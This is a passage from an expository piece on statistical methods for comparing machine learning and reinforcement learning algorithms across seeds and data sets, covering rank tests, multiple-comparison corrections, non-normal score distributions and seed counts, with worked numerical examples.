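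*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether language models give in to users who challenge their answers, shows how much can depend on which tests are corrected together. It applied Holm's correction to three different groupings of its tests. One result, the position interaction, did not survive when all the paper's comparisons formed one family, but it did when the family contained only the primary hypotheses. The paper adopted the narrower family, arguing that the wide one penalised it for repeating tests and running control checks. That is a fair argument, and the paper reported all three groupings so that readers could judge. Still, a result that depends on the grouping is weaker evidence than one that survives all of them, especially if the researcher chose the family after seeing the p-values.

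## 2006 to 2016: machine learning adopts rank tests and finds faults

All three procedures had been published by 1979, but in the early 2000s machine learning researchers who tested their results still mostly ran t-tests on pairs of algorithms. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) examined 174 papers from five years of a leading conference, each comparing at least two learning algorithms. Depending on the year, between a quarter and a half of them used some procedure to compare the algorithms overall. Only a few papers a year applied the Bonferroni correction.

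### Demšar's recommendation

The typical paper in that survey gave each of several classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) one score on each of many data sets. Demšar thought averaging these scores made little sense, because a point of accuracy on an easy data set is not comparable with a point on a hard one. ANOVA has the same problem, and its repeated-measures version also assumes something similar to equal variances, which Demšar saw no reason to accept.

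Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks the classifiers separately on each data set. With $k$ classifiers, $b$ data sets and $\bar{R}_j$ for the average of classifier $j$'s ranks, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12\,b}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j \bar{R}_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

If this is significant, the Nemenyi test compares all pairs. Two classifiers differ significantly when their average ranks differ by more than a critical difference, $q\sqrt{k(k+1)/6b}$, where $q$ grows with the number of classifiers.

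Demšar's worked example compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The original version had an average rank of 3.14, and the three tuned versions had 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any pair, because the largest gap in average rank was 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. If a researcher had planned only to compare each tuned version with the original, there would have been three comparisons instead of six. Their p-values were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, and Holm's procedure finds the first two significant. Demšar therefore advised against testing all pairs when the question is only whether a new method beats the existing ones. García and Herrera (2008) later presented more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

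The sample size in these tests is the number of data sets, $b$. Training each classifier more times makes its score on a data set more reliable but does not increase $b$.

### Matched blocks or independent runs

The Friedman test suits scores in matched blocks, such as all the agents' scores in the same environment, while the Kruskal-Wallis test suits independent runs in a single environment. Conover and Iman made the same distinction in 1979, and choosing the wrong test can seriously weaken an analysis.

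Suppose three agents score 10, 11 and 12 in one environment, 30, 31 and 32 in the next, and so on up to 90, 91 and 92 in the fifth. The third agent scores highest in every environment. The Friedman statistic is 10, its largest possible value, and the exact p-value is 6/7,776, or 0.0008. If a researcher instead pools the fifteen scores and runs a Kruskal-Wallis test, H is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.78, because the differences between environments are much larger than those between agents.

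The opposite mistake is to use the Friedman test on independent seeds. In the running example, nothing links A's first run to B's first run, so the researcher would have to match runs arbitrarily. If each agent's runs are matched from lowest to highest, the Friedman statistic is 8.4, with an exact p-value of 0.0085. Matching A's 73 with B's 31, A's 70 with B's 68, and B's 82 with C's 77 lowers the statistic to 5.2 and raises the p-value to 0.093. The Kruskal-Wallis H is 8.78 in either case.

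Many studies train several seeds in each of several environments. For this design, Conover and Iman give a version of the Friedman test that ranks all the runs within an environment together. Demšar could not use such versions for classifiers, because they require independent observations and the repeated samples from one data set overlap. Separately trained seeds are independent. The test's result concerns the particular environments used, whereas Demšar's approach treats the data sets as a sample of the problems a classifier might face.

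Researchers in evolutionary computation, who evolve populations of programs, also compare independent runs. In *Runtime phylogenetic analysis enables extreme subsampling for test-based problems*, Lalejini, Sanson and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of choosing which test cases to run on each program. They repeated each condition 20 times on three diagnostic problems and screened the results with a Kruskal-Wallis test. If the result was significant, they ran a Wilcoxon rank-sum (Mann-Whitney) test on each pair and applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction. The Wilcoxon test takes the place of the Conover-Iman comparison and ranks each pair afresh instead of reusing the Kruskal-Wallis ranks.

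### A verdict that depends on the other agents

That replacement avoids a fault that Alessio Benavoli, Giorgio Corani and Francesca Mangili described in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, published in 2016 in the same journal as Demšar's paper. When a test compares two algorithms by their average ranks among all the algorithms, the result can depend on which others are in the experiment.

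In the first example, A and B are tested on 20 data sets and each wins ten by the same margin, so any sensible test of the two gives a p-value of 1. The example then adds three more algorithms. On the ten data sets where B beats A, all three fall between A and B. On the other ten, two of them beat both and one loses to both. The average ranks of A and B are now 1.5 apart, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the test on average ranks finds a significant difference between A and B.

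Such a pool can arise from ordinary research practice, because a paper often includes weaker variants of its own new algorithm. When the new algorithm wins, the old one may come last, behind all the variants, but when the old one wins, it is only one place ahead of the new one. If this happens with three variants on 20 data sets, and the old and new algorithms each win on ten, the new one's average rank is better by 1.5. The critical difference from Demšar's tables is 1.36, so the researcher could report a significant improvement even though the two algorithms won equally often.

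The other algorithms in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili simulated two algorithms whose average scores differed by 1.5 standard deviations, along with three far better ones, on 20 data sets. A sign test, which counts only wins, detected the difference 94% of the time. The rank test detected it 4.6% of the time, even without a correction for multiple comparisons, because the result was significant only if the better of the two won on practically all 20 data sets. In a comparison of seven real classifiers on 54 data sets, two of them differed significantly in seven of the ten possible sets of four that included both, but not in the other three.

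Their paper deals only with the Friedman test, but the argument also applies to Kruskal-Wallis, because the difference between two designs' mean joint ranks depends partly on their results against the other designs. In the running example, the uncorrected Conover-Iman p-value for A and B is 0.19. Adding a design D whose five runs all score between 73 and 75 widens the gap between A and B from 2.6 to 5.6 ranks, because B beats D in 60% of pairings and A never does. The p-value falls to 0.031, although A's and B's scores have not changed. Holm's correction for six pairs raises it to 0.093, so here the correction happens to prevent the false impression. The Mann-Whitney p-value for A and B is 0.31 with or without D.

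The Friedman and Nemenyi tests remain common. In *MARS*, Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) call them the long-standing gold standard but object that ranks ignore the size of a win. In one of their invented examples, method A scores 0.95 against B's 0.50 on half the data sets and 0.94 against B's 0.95 on the rest, yet their average ranks are equal. They propose multiplying each rank by a weight that grows as a method's score approaches the worst on that data set. This separates A from B, but it also makes their comparison depend more on which other methods are included. In the example, a third method scores 0.30 on every data set, and the weighted ranks of A and B differ by 2.2. If the third method had scored 0, they would differ by 0.9.

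### Two identical agents and a better one

Dependence on the pool also affects false positives. Suppose A and B are the same design under two names, and every run of C beats every run of A and B. In this partial null, any significant difference between A and B is a false positive.

With three seeds each, A and B share the joint ranks 1 to 6, and C holds 7, 8 and 9. Since A and B are identical, all 20 ways of dividing six ranks between them are equally likely. In two of the 20, one design gets 1, 2 and 3 and the other gets 4, 5 and 6. The rank sums are then 6, 15 and 24, H is 7.2, and the Conover-Iman statistic for A and B is

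$$t = \frac{5 - 2}{\sqrt{7.5 \times \dfrac{8 - 7.2}{6} \times \dfrac{2}{3}}} = \frac{3}{0.816} = 3.67$$

With 6 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.010, and Holm's correction raises it to 0.021. The next most extreme division, 1, 2 and 4 against 3, 5 and 6, gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.083. The procedure therefore finds a difference between two identical designs in 2 cases out of 20, or 10% of the time, when the rate should be at most 5%.

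Neither the Kruskal-Wallis test nor Holm's procedure prevents the false positive between A and B. Because of C, H is significant whenever A and B appear to differ, so the Kruskal-Wallis test does not block the comparison. Holm's procedure correctly rejects the null hypotheses for the comparisons with C first, then tests A against B at the full 0.05 level. This would be safe if the p-value for A and B were valid, as Holm's proof requires, but here it falls below 0.05 about twice as often as it should.

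Adding seeds hardly changes the rate. The table gives the probability of a false positive between A and B for three pairwise tests, each with Holm's correction.

| Seeds per design | Ways to divide the ranks of A and B | Conover-Iman | Dunn | Mann-Whitney (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70 | 11.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 252 | 9.5% | 0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 8.9% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
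| Very many | | 9.0% | 0.3% | 5.0% |

The figure for five seeds is 24/252. A reader can check it by listing the ways to split the ranks 1 to 10 into two groups of five and applying the formula to each.

The last row shows where the error comes from. With $n$ seeds per design, the runs of A and B are scattered over $2n$ ranks, so their ranks have a variance of about $(2n)^2/12$. C's runs occupy only $n$ ranks and have a variance of about $n^2/12$. Conover-Iman averages the three:

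$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{4n^2}{12} + \frac{4n^2}{12} + \frac{n^2}{12}\right) = \frac{3n^2}{12}$$

This is three quarters of the variance relevant to comparing A with B. The $t$ statistic is therefore too large by a factor of $\sqrt{4/3}$, or 1.15, so a threshold of 1.96 works like one of 1.70 and has a false positive rate of 9%.

Adding more good designs makes this worse, since each one that overlaps with no other adds another small variance to the average. With many seeds, the false-positive rate for A and B rises to about 15% when there are five designs and 22% when there are ten. A benchmark table comes close to this situation when it has two similar weak baselines and a series of better agents, each clearly ahead of the last. The risk is then of falsely claiming that the two baselines differ, not of making a false claim about the leading agent.

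### Why Dunn's test errs the other way

Dunn's test uses the variance of all the ranks, which in this example is about $(3n)^2/12$. That is 2.25 times the variance relevant to A and B, so $z$ is too small by a factor of 1.5 and the threshold of 1.96 is effectively 2.94.

However, Dunn's test would also miss a real difference between A and B. With five seeds per design and C holding the top five ranks, the mean ranks of A and B can differ by at most 5, but Dunn's test requires a difference of 5.5 even without a correction. Complete separation of A and B can be significant only with at least seven seeds per design. Exact tables don't solve the problem either. According to the University of York's *Critical Values dα for Multiple Comparisons based on the Kruskal-Wallis Test*, the rank sums of two of three groups of five must differ by at least 33 to be significant at the 5% level, but those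 of A and B can differ by at most 25 when both rank below C.

Dunn's test is not always conservative either. Dunn stated the guarantee against false positives only for when no groups differ. Oude Voshaar (1980), in *(k − 1)-Mean Significance Levels of Nonparametric Multiple Comparisons Procedures*, studied large samples in which all the groups but one are identical. When the distributions are very skewed, the probability of finding a false difference among the identical groups can exceed the chosen level, even if the remaining group differs only by a shift.

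Dunn's test can give too many false positives when designs often collapse. Suppose half of A's runs and half of B's fall below all of C's, and the rest lie above them. The ranks of A and B are then at the two ends of the list and vary more than the ranks as a whole, so an uncorrected Dunn comparison of A and B gives a false positive about 10% of the time. With three designs, the Bonferroni rule divides 0.05 by three, which brings this rate just below 5%.

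### What simulations found

Dolgun and Demirhan (2017), in *Performance of nonparametric multiple comparison tests under heteroscedasticity*, simulated 288 combinations of the number and size of the groups, the differences between them, the inequality of their variances, the dependence between observations and the skew of the scores. They measured three kinds of error rate and four kinds of power. Conover's procedure had high power in many of these settings but could not control the false positive rate. They recommended ranking each pair of groups separately and using Holm's approach when there are few groups, and Dunn's method when there are more.

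This agrees with the calculation above but doesn't directly confirm it. Their simulations were designed to violate ANOVA's assumptions, so some of the false positives may come from unequal spread instead. Cribbie and Keselman (2003), in *The effects of nonnormality on parametric, nonparametric and model comparison approaches*, found that pairwise comparisons with the Kruskal-Wallis statistic controlled false positives well when the variances were equal, but that error rates were severely inflated when they were not.

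Conover and Iman's simulation also included a partial null, but with normal scores their method declared the identical pair different in only 3.3% of cases. The two better groups in that simulation varied more than the identical pair and overlapped with it, so they did not lower the pooled variance as C does. In the weaker of the two conditions, about two thirds of the experiments also ended at the Kruskal-Wallis test, before any pairs were compared. The 10% rate applies when the other designs are clearly better than A and B and at least as consistent, and it falls as they overlap more with A and B.

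### The case for joint ranks

Dinno describes the Conover-Iman test as strictly more powerful than Dunn's test once the Kruskal-Wallis test is significant, and the Kruskal-Wallis test still limits false claims when no designs differ. A researcher who mainly wants to know which of several agents to give more training runs may accept a 10% error rate on some pairs, especially since with three seeds the alternative test can't detect any differences.

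Some of the extra power comes only from a looser threshold, though. In the example with five seeds and C on top, Conover-Iman finds a difference between A and B whenever the exact Mann-Whitney test does, and also in cases where the exact p-value is 0.056 or 0.095. Someone who would accept those results could just as well run the Mann-Whitney test at the 0.10 level and report that level.

Another advantage of joint ranks is that they always put the designs in a single order, whereas ranking each pair separately can produce a cycle. Suppose A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. With enough seeds, separate tests would find each design significantly better than the next, but the mean joint ranks would be nearly equal. Whether the cycle is a defect depends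 on the question. If someone asks only whether A beats B, the separate test gives the correct answer and C is irrelevant.

### Ranking each pair separately

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommend tests that use only the two algorithms in question, with a correction for the number of pairs. Their choices, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, need matched scores. For independent seeds the equivalent is the Mann-Whitney test, as Lalejini and colleagues used it. (Benavoli and Corani went further a year later. In *Time for a Change*, written with Demšar and Marco Zaffalon, they urged machine learning to give up tests of null hypotheses in favour of Bayesian analysis.)

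A version made for comparing all pairs is the Steel-Dwass-Critchlow-Fligner procedure. Steel and Dwass proposed it independently around 1960, and Critchlow and Fligner later extended it to groups of unequal size and added confidence intervals. SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure* describes the software version, which ranks the scores of each pair by themselves and standardises the result:

$$T = \frac{\bar{R}_i - \bar{R}_j}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_i+n_j)(n_i+n_j+1)}{12}\left(\dfrac{1}{n_i}+\dfrac{1}{n_j}\right)}}$$

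Here $\bar{R}_i$ and $\bar{R}_j$ are the mean ranks within the pair. The researcher compares each $T$ with a critical value, which the largest pairwise statistic would exceed only 5% of the time if every design were identical. For three designs and large samples, the critical value is 2.34.

Mansouri and Zhang (2018), in *Simultaneous Rank Tests in Analysis of Covariance Based on Pairwise Ranking*, report a general consensus in favour of separate rankings because these give strong control of the family-wise error rate, while joint rankings give only weak control. They also note that exact tables for separate rankings exist only for three groups, so most users must use approximations.

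In the running example, $T$ is 2.61 for A and C, 2.19 for B and C, and 1.15 for A and B. Only A and C differ significantly, and the p-value for B and C is about 0.07. Mann-Whitney tests with Holm's correction gave a similar p-value for B and C (0.063), while Conover-Iman with Holm gave 0.022. The claim that C beats B therefore depends on a method whose p-values can be too small. A closed test of the three designs, if the researcher had planned it in advance, would still support the claim.

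Separate rankings have drawbacks. Lin and Haseman found that the Steel-Dwass procedure, like Dunn's test, had too little power. With three designs, the procedure needs at least five seeds per design to find a significant difference, as do Mann-Whitney tests with Holm's correction. With four seeds, the largest possible $T$ is 2.31, just under the threshold. For a claim that one particular agent beats another, the better error control seems worth an extra seed or two per design. If a researcher can train only three or four seeds per design, the Conover-Iman comparisons can help in choosing which agents to train again, but a p-value just below 0.05 is weak support for a published ranking.

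## From 2017: why scores across seeds are often not normal

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards. All ten used the same algorithm, TRPO, with the same settings but different random seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score over training. The two curves were so far apart that a reader could have thought they came from different algorithms.

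The paper gives a t statistic of −9.09 and a p-value of 0.0016 for this difference. Both are averages over the whole of training. They cannot come from one test of the final scores, because with five runs per group a t of −9.09 gives a p-value of about 0.00002. The result also comes from only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that chance can produce such a gap, but not how often it does. This mattered because most of the seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used about three to five runs, and two reported only their best runs.

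Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often tests find a difference between identical algorithms. In their first example, two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah differed significantly (p = 0.031 with Welch's t-test), although both sets came from the same code for an algorithm called DDPG. They then took 42 runs of one DDPG variant, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested the difference. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, rejected about 10% of the time. Welch's test rejected slightly more often than the intended 5%. They suspected that the shape of the score distribution caused this small excess, since the histogram of the 42 runs seemed to have two peaks.

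### Limits, peaks and tails

Success rates must lie between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution has no limits. This hardly matters when scores are in the middle of the range. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach goals on an 8×8 grid, and their success rates after training ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, which is a wide spread but not close to either limit. Scores near a limit cannot be normally distributed. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would put 16% of runs above 1. Real scores must instead pile up just below 1, with a tail of worse runs.

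Some agents' scores vary much less across seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data, so their behaviour during training cannot change what they learn from. The average variance across seeds in its four environments corresponds to a standard deviation of only 5 to 7 percentage points. But for two of the four algorithms, the more successful settings were often more variable, which conflicts with ANOVA's assumption of equal variances. A small variance also doesn't show that scores are normally distributed, since a few bad runs among many good ones can produce it.

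Scores form separate peaks when runs settle into different behaviours. In Swimmer, another simulated robot task used by Henderson and colleagues, an agent can curl up and flail for a score of about 130 without learning to swim. This behaviour is a local optimum, meaning that small changes only make it worse. Runs that get stuck there cluster around 130, and runs that escape score higher. Scores on the driving task of Patterson and colleagues also had two peaks. If every agent scored at one peak or the other, the mean they report would imply that one in eight agents was in the better group, and a sample of five agents would include none of them about half the time.

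The shape of the score distribution can also change when a researcher adjusts a setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated the score distributions of DQN from 250 samples per setting. The distributions differed greatly between environments and between step sizes, which control how far each update moves the weights. With one step size on Lunar Lander, a landing task, most runs did well but a long tail did much worse. An experiment with three seeds would most likely have included only good runs. Two versions of one algorithm can therefore have differently shaped distributions, and when they do, a rank test does not compare their medians.

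Scores often have a long left tail when a failure ends the attempt. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright, and the random noise DDPG adds to its actions to explore can cause sudden falls. A fall ends the episode, so the agent earns no more reward. From five runs of each algorithm, Henderson and colleagues estimated a 95% interval of 607 to 2,370 for DDPG's mean, about eight times as wide as TRPO's interval of 2,854 to 3,076.

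Ceilings instead make many scores nearly equal. Hopper episodes stop after 1,000 steps, and an agent that merely stays upright until then collects roughly 1,000 points in survival bonuses. DDPG agents often did this, so their similar scores reflect the episode length more than their skill at hopping.

### Pairs of agents that invent a language

In emergent communication, researchers train agents to develop their own signals. Typically, a sender sees an object and describes it in a message, and a receiver acts on the message. Each run trains one such pair. The networks start with random weights and no list of words, so their first messages are random, as *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) explains. Different seeds can therefore lead to different languages. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) found that separately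 trained pairs learned very different protocols, and that agents had much more trouble communicating with unfamiliar partners than with their own.

Different protocols can produce similar scores. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), some pairs agreed on what their signals meant, while others misinterpreted each other but still acted correctly. Both kinds of pair reached high scores, so a rank test on those scores could not have told them apart reliably. The difference appeared when a third agent joined, because the groups that had relied on misunderstandings could not return to the best score and many scored around chance.

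Other pairs never learn to communicate at all. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), runs of a number-guessing game divided into successes and failures. The failed runs had more varied messages than the successful ones in some settings and less varied ones in others. Researchers therefore can't use message variety as an independent criterion for excluding failed runs.

*Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) compared agents that could imitate an existing signal with agents that could not, using ten seeds each. Seven runs in each condition failed to converge, and the paper plots only the three that succeeded. Three runs per condition are too few for a Mann-Whitney test to find a significant difference. Including the failures would not help much. Even if all the failed runs tied and every successful run in one condition beat every successful run in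 the other, the better condition would win only 54.5% of pairings, counting ties as half, and the p-value would be about 0.7. It is more sensible to report the convergence rate and the scores of the converged runs separately.

The failures also depended on the training method. When the researchers switched from an evolutionary method to MAPPO, a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm, all ten seeds succeeded in every setting.

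### Six tests on simulated and real scores

In 2019, Colas and colleagues examined how such shapes affect statistical tests. They trained two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and treated each set of final scores as a distribution. They also simulated normal scores, lognormal scores (with a long right tail) and bimodal scores (an even mixture of two normal distributions).

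They compared six tests: the t-test, Welch's t-test, the Mann-Whitney test, a ranked t-test, a bootstrap test and a permutation test. The ranked t-test ranks both groups' scores together and runs a t-test on the ranks. With only two designs, this is the same calculation as the Conover-Iman comparison.

To measure false positives, they gave two distributions the same centre, drew samples of equal size from both and tested them at the 0.05 level. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination. The centre was the median for the two rank tests and the mean for the other four. The table summarises the false-positive rates for the t-tests and rank tests.

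| Scores compared | t-test and Welch's t-test | Mann-Whitney and ranked t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape and spread | About 5% | About 5% or less, but the ranked t-test is much too high below five seeds |
| Two bimodal, one twice as spread out | Slightly above 5% with fewer than ten seeds | Above 10%, and more seeds do not help |
| Two lognormal, one twice as spread out | About 7%, even with 50 seeds | At most 5% with more than ten seeds |
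| Normal and lognormal, same spread | Slightly above 5% | Very high, and rising with more seeds |
| Normal and lognormal, the lognormal twice as spread out | About 10%, even with many seeds | Very high |
| SAC and TD3 | No marked increase | Slightly raised for the ranked t-test |

The rank tests did worst when the two score distributions had different shapes, which is further evidence against choosing them as a rule whenever scores are not normal. The comparison of real agents was much less troubling, but it covers only one pair of algorithms in one environment.

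For two identical designs without ties, we can calculate the rank tests' false-positive rates exactly by counting the possible sets of ranks.

| Seeds per design | Ranked t-test | Mann-Whitney (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 4.3% |

With three seeds per group, the ranked t-test rejects whenever the two groups do not overlap, which happens by chance in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements. Running a Kruskal-Wallis test first prevents this false positive only if the researcher uses the exact p-value, which is 0.10. The chi-square approximation gives 0.0495, so the test still rejects at the 0.05 level. The approximation is usually too cautious with three designs, but here, with two, it is too lenient.

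The bootstrap test had very high false-positive rates with fewer than about 40 seeds. The permutation test also did badly with fewer than five seeds, but probably because of how it was programmed. With two seeds per group and normally distributed scores whose means were half a standard deviation apart, it rejected the null hypothesis 30% of the time. A standard permutation test can never reject with two seeds per group, because it counts the observed arrangement among the possible ones, which makes its smallest p-value 2/6, or 0.33.

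### A test of wins, judged by medians

Colas and colleagues treat the Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of medians rather than of how often one design outscores the other. This makes the test's error rate look higher when two designs have equal medians but one outscores the other more often.

Suppose design F's scores are spread evenly between 65 and 75. Half of design G's runs score between 68 and 70, and the other half between 70 and 90. Both medians are 70, but a run of G outscores a run of F in 67% of pairings, because runs in G's upper half nearly always score higher than runs of F. With ten seeds per design, a Mann-Whitney test would reject the null hypothesis about a fifth of the time, and with 50 seeds, more than four fifths of the time.

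This accounts for at least part of the poor results with one skewed distribution. The better explanation for why the rate rises with more seeds is an unequal win rate, as it was for Zimmerman's simulations. Colas and colleagues instead attribute the rise to a larger sample containing more runs from the long tail, but the share of runs in the tail stays the same.

The choice of centre also explains why rank tests had little trouble with two lognormal distributions here, although Zimmerman found an error rate of 39% for them. Colas and colleagues gave the distributions equal medians rather than the equal means Zimmerman used.

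The error for bimodal scores is a real fault of the rank tests. Suppose both distributions have two narrow, equally likely peaks around the same centre, and one is twice as spread out as the other. All the runs of the narrower design fall between the peaks of the wider one. A run of either design beats a run of the other half the time, so the null hypothesis of equal win rates is true, and so are those of equal means and equal medians. In a sample of $n$ runs per design, the observed win rate depends only on how many of the wider design's runs land in its upper peak. Its standard deviation is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, but the Mann-Whitney formula gives about $0.41/\sqrt{n}$. The usual threshold of 1.96 therefore works like one of 1.60, and the false-positive rate stays at about 11% however many seeds the researcher adds.

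This situation can arise with trained agents. One design might always reach a moderate score, while another either solves the task or fails completely.

### How many seeds

To measure power, Colas and colleagues shifted one of the two distributions and repeated each comparison 10,000 times. The table gives the share of significant results with 20 seeds per design and a difference of one pooled standard deviation.

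| Scores compared | Welch's t-test | Mann-Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| Two bimodal, same spread | 0.870 | 0.807 |
| Two bimodal, one twice as spread out | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| Two lognormal, same spread | 0.864 | 0.979 |
| SAC and TD3 | 0.876 | 0.887 |

The Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks, does clearly better than Welch's test on lognormal scores but clearly worse on bimodal scores with unequal spread. For the real agents, the two tests are nearly equal at this size of difference. With a difference of half a standard deviation and 50 seeds, Mann-Whitney detected the difference 86% of the time and Welch's test 72%.

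Their guideline for 80% power is 20 seeds per design for a difference of one standard deviation, about 100 for half a standard deviation and 5 to 10 for two. The 100 is generous, since the usual power formula for normal scores gives 64.

They also report that detecting the actual difference between SAC and TD3, in which SAC scored higher, takes 10 to 15 seeds with tests of means and 15 to 20 with rank tests. But the column labels for the t-tests and rank tests appear to be swapped in their results table. It shows the Mann-Whitney test detecting the difference 11% of the time with two seeds and 20% with three, though the test cannot reach significance with so few. The t-test column has zeros in both places, as the Mann-Whitney column should. If the labels are swapped, the rank tests needed fewer seeds for this pair, 10 to 15 compared with 15 to 20 for the tests of means.

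Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test with a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, to compensate for its slightly raised error rate. They advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 seeds, the permutation test with fewer than 10, and rank tests unless the researcher has carefully checked the tests' assumptions. This is reasonable advice for comparing mean scores. But detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80% power takes about 25 seeds per design at the 0.01 level, compared with 17 at 0.05.

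A small pilot study can lead researchers to plan for too few seeds. Colas and colleagues calculated in 2018 that detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 seeds per design. A researcher who estimates the standard deviation from five pilot runs can easily get a value 40% too low, and would then plan for only seven seeds per design. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

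### 2026: up to 100 seeds per method

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of helping an agent learn by letting it consult an expert, meaning an existing controller such as a hand-tuned autopilot. All five build on SAC, which was also the baseline without an expert. The study used far more runs than usual, with 100 seeds per method on each of three control tasks and 50 on CheetahRun, another running task. Each run's score was its average reward over the last 200,000 of a million training steps.

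Two of the four tasks, Plane3DCircle and CheetahRun, had score distributions with heavy left tails, which the paper attributes to seeds that crash early. In Plane3DCircle, a simulated aircraft has to fly in a circle, and a crash ends the episode. CheetahRun episodes cannot end early, so a crash there presumably means that training failed. The distribution of plain SAC's scores on Plane3DCircle also had several peaks.

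If 5% of a method's runs crash, five seeds will usually include no crash, while 50 seeds will include at least one 92% of the time.

Because of these shapes, Berthelot and colleagues used Mann-Whitney tests instead of t-tests. They compared each of the five methods with SAC and applied Holm's correction separately within each task. They did not need an omnibus test, since they had a fixed baseline and Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate by itself. The table shows some of the results as interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs and so leave out crashed runs if no more than 25% crash.

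| Task | SAC | Compared method | Its score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane3DCircle | −6,099 | IBRL | 9,536 | below 0.001 |
| Plane3DCircle | −6,099 | Residual SAC | 3,211 | below 0.001 |
| FourTank (controlling water levels) | 243.1 | IBRL | 239.4 | below 0.05 |
| GlassFurnace (controlling heat) | 5,406 | IBRL | 5,413 | below 0.01 |

They argue that a test based only on the order of the scores works with both long tails and multiple peaks. This is true of long tails but less true of multiple peaks, as the results for bimodal scores show. On Plane3DCircle, the differences are so large that the choice of test hardly matters.

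IBRL's lead over SAC on GlassFurnace is only about 0.1%, and its deficit on FourTank is only 1.5%. With 100 seeds per method, an uncorrected Mann-Whitney test has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of about 61%, and differently shaped score distributions can produce that win rate even when their averages are equal. These two results are evidence that the distributions differ, but a claim about average performance would also need a test of means.

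## From 2021: intervals, permutation tests and paired seeds as alternatives

Berthelot and colleagues summarised their runs with interquartile means, which spread through reinforcement learning after the 2021 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. In it, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues argued that researchers should report intervals showing how uncertain their scores are, instead of single numbers or statements of statistical significance.

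### Intervals for a whole benchmark

Their main example was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. Papers usually trained a few runs per game and ranked algorithms by their median score across the games. Agarwal and colleagues trained 100 runs per game for several published algorithms, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what medians a paper with fewer runs could have reported. The medians varied so much that chance could change the ranking. An agent could also score zero on almost half of the games without lowering its median. A few games with very high scores can dominate the mean.

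The interquartile mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, averages the middle half of the runs, pooled across all games. With 26 games and five runs each, it drops the 32 lowest and 32 highest of the 130 scores. It is steadier than the median because it averages many scores, but it can drop all 25 failures of an agent that fails every run on five games.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the interval with a stratified bootstrap. This method resamples each game's runs with replacement, keeping the original number of runs per game, and then recalculates the interquartile mean from all the resampled runs. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It shows how much the result might vary with new seeds on the same 26 games, but not with new games.

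This works with fairly few runs per game because the games together supply many runs. It works badly for a single task with five runs, as the bootstrap's high error rates in the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues suggest. In the running example, every run of C beats every run of A, so C also wins every pairing in every resample, and the bootstrap interval for its win rate is 100% to 100%. But if C actually fell below all of A's runs one time in five and beat them all otherwise, its true win rate would be 80%, and all five of its runs would still beat A's about a third of the time.

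Agarwal and colleagues also recommended reporting the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. Over $M$ tasks it is

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{U_m}{n_X\,n_Y}$$

Here $U_m$ is the Mann-Whitney statistic, the number of pairings that X wins on task $m$ with ties counted as half, and $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of runs. For C and B, C's ranks among the ten scores are 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 38. Subtracting 15, the smallest possible sum of five ranks, gives $U = 23$, and 23/25 is 0.92. The probability of improvement is therefore the win rate that the Mann-Whitney test compares with 50%, averaged over tasks. Like the Mann-Whitney test, it ignores how large the wins are. The average can also hide disagreement between tasks, since an algorithm that always wins on half of them and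 always loses on the rest gets 0.5.

### What one more run would do

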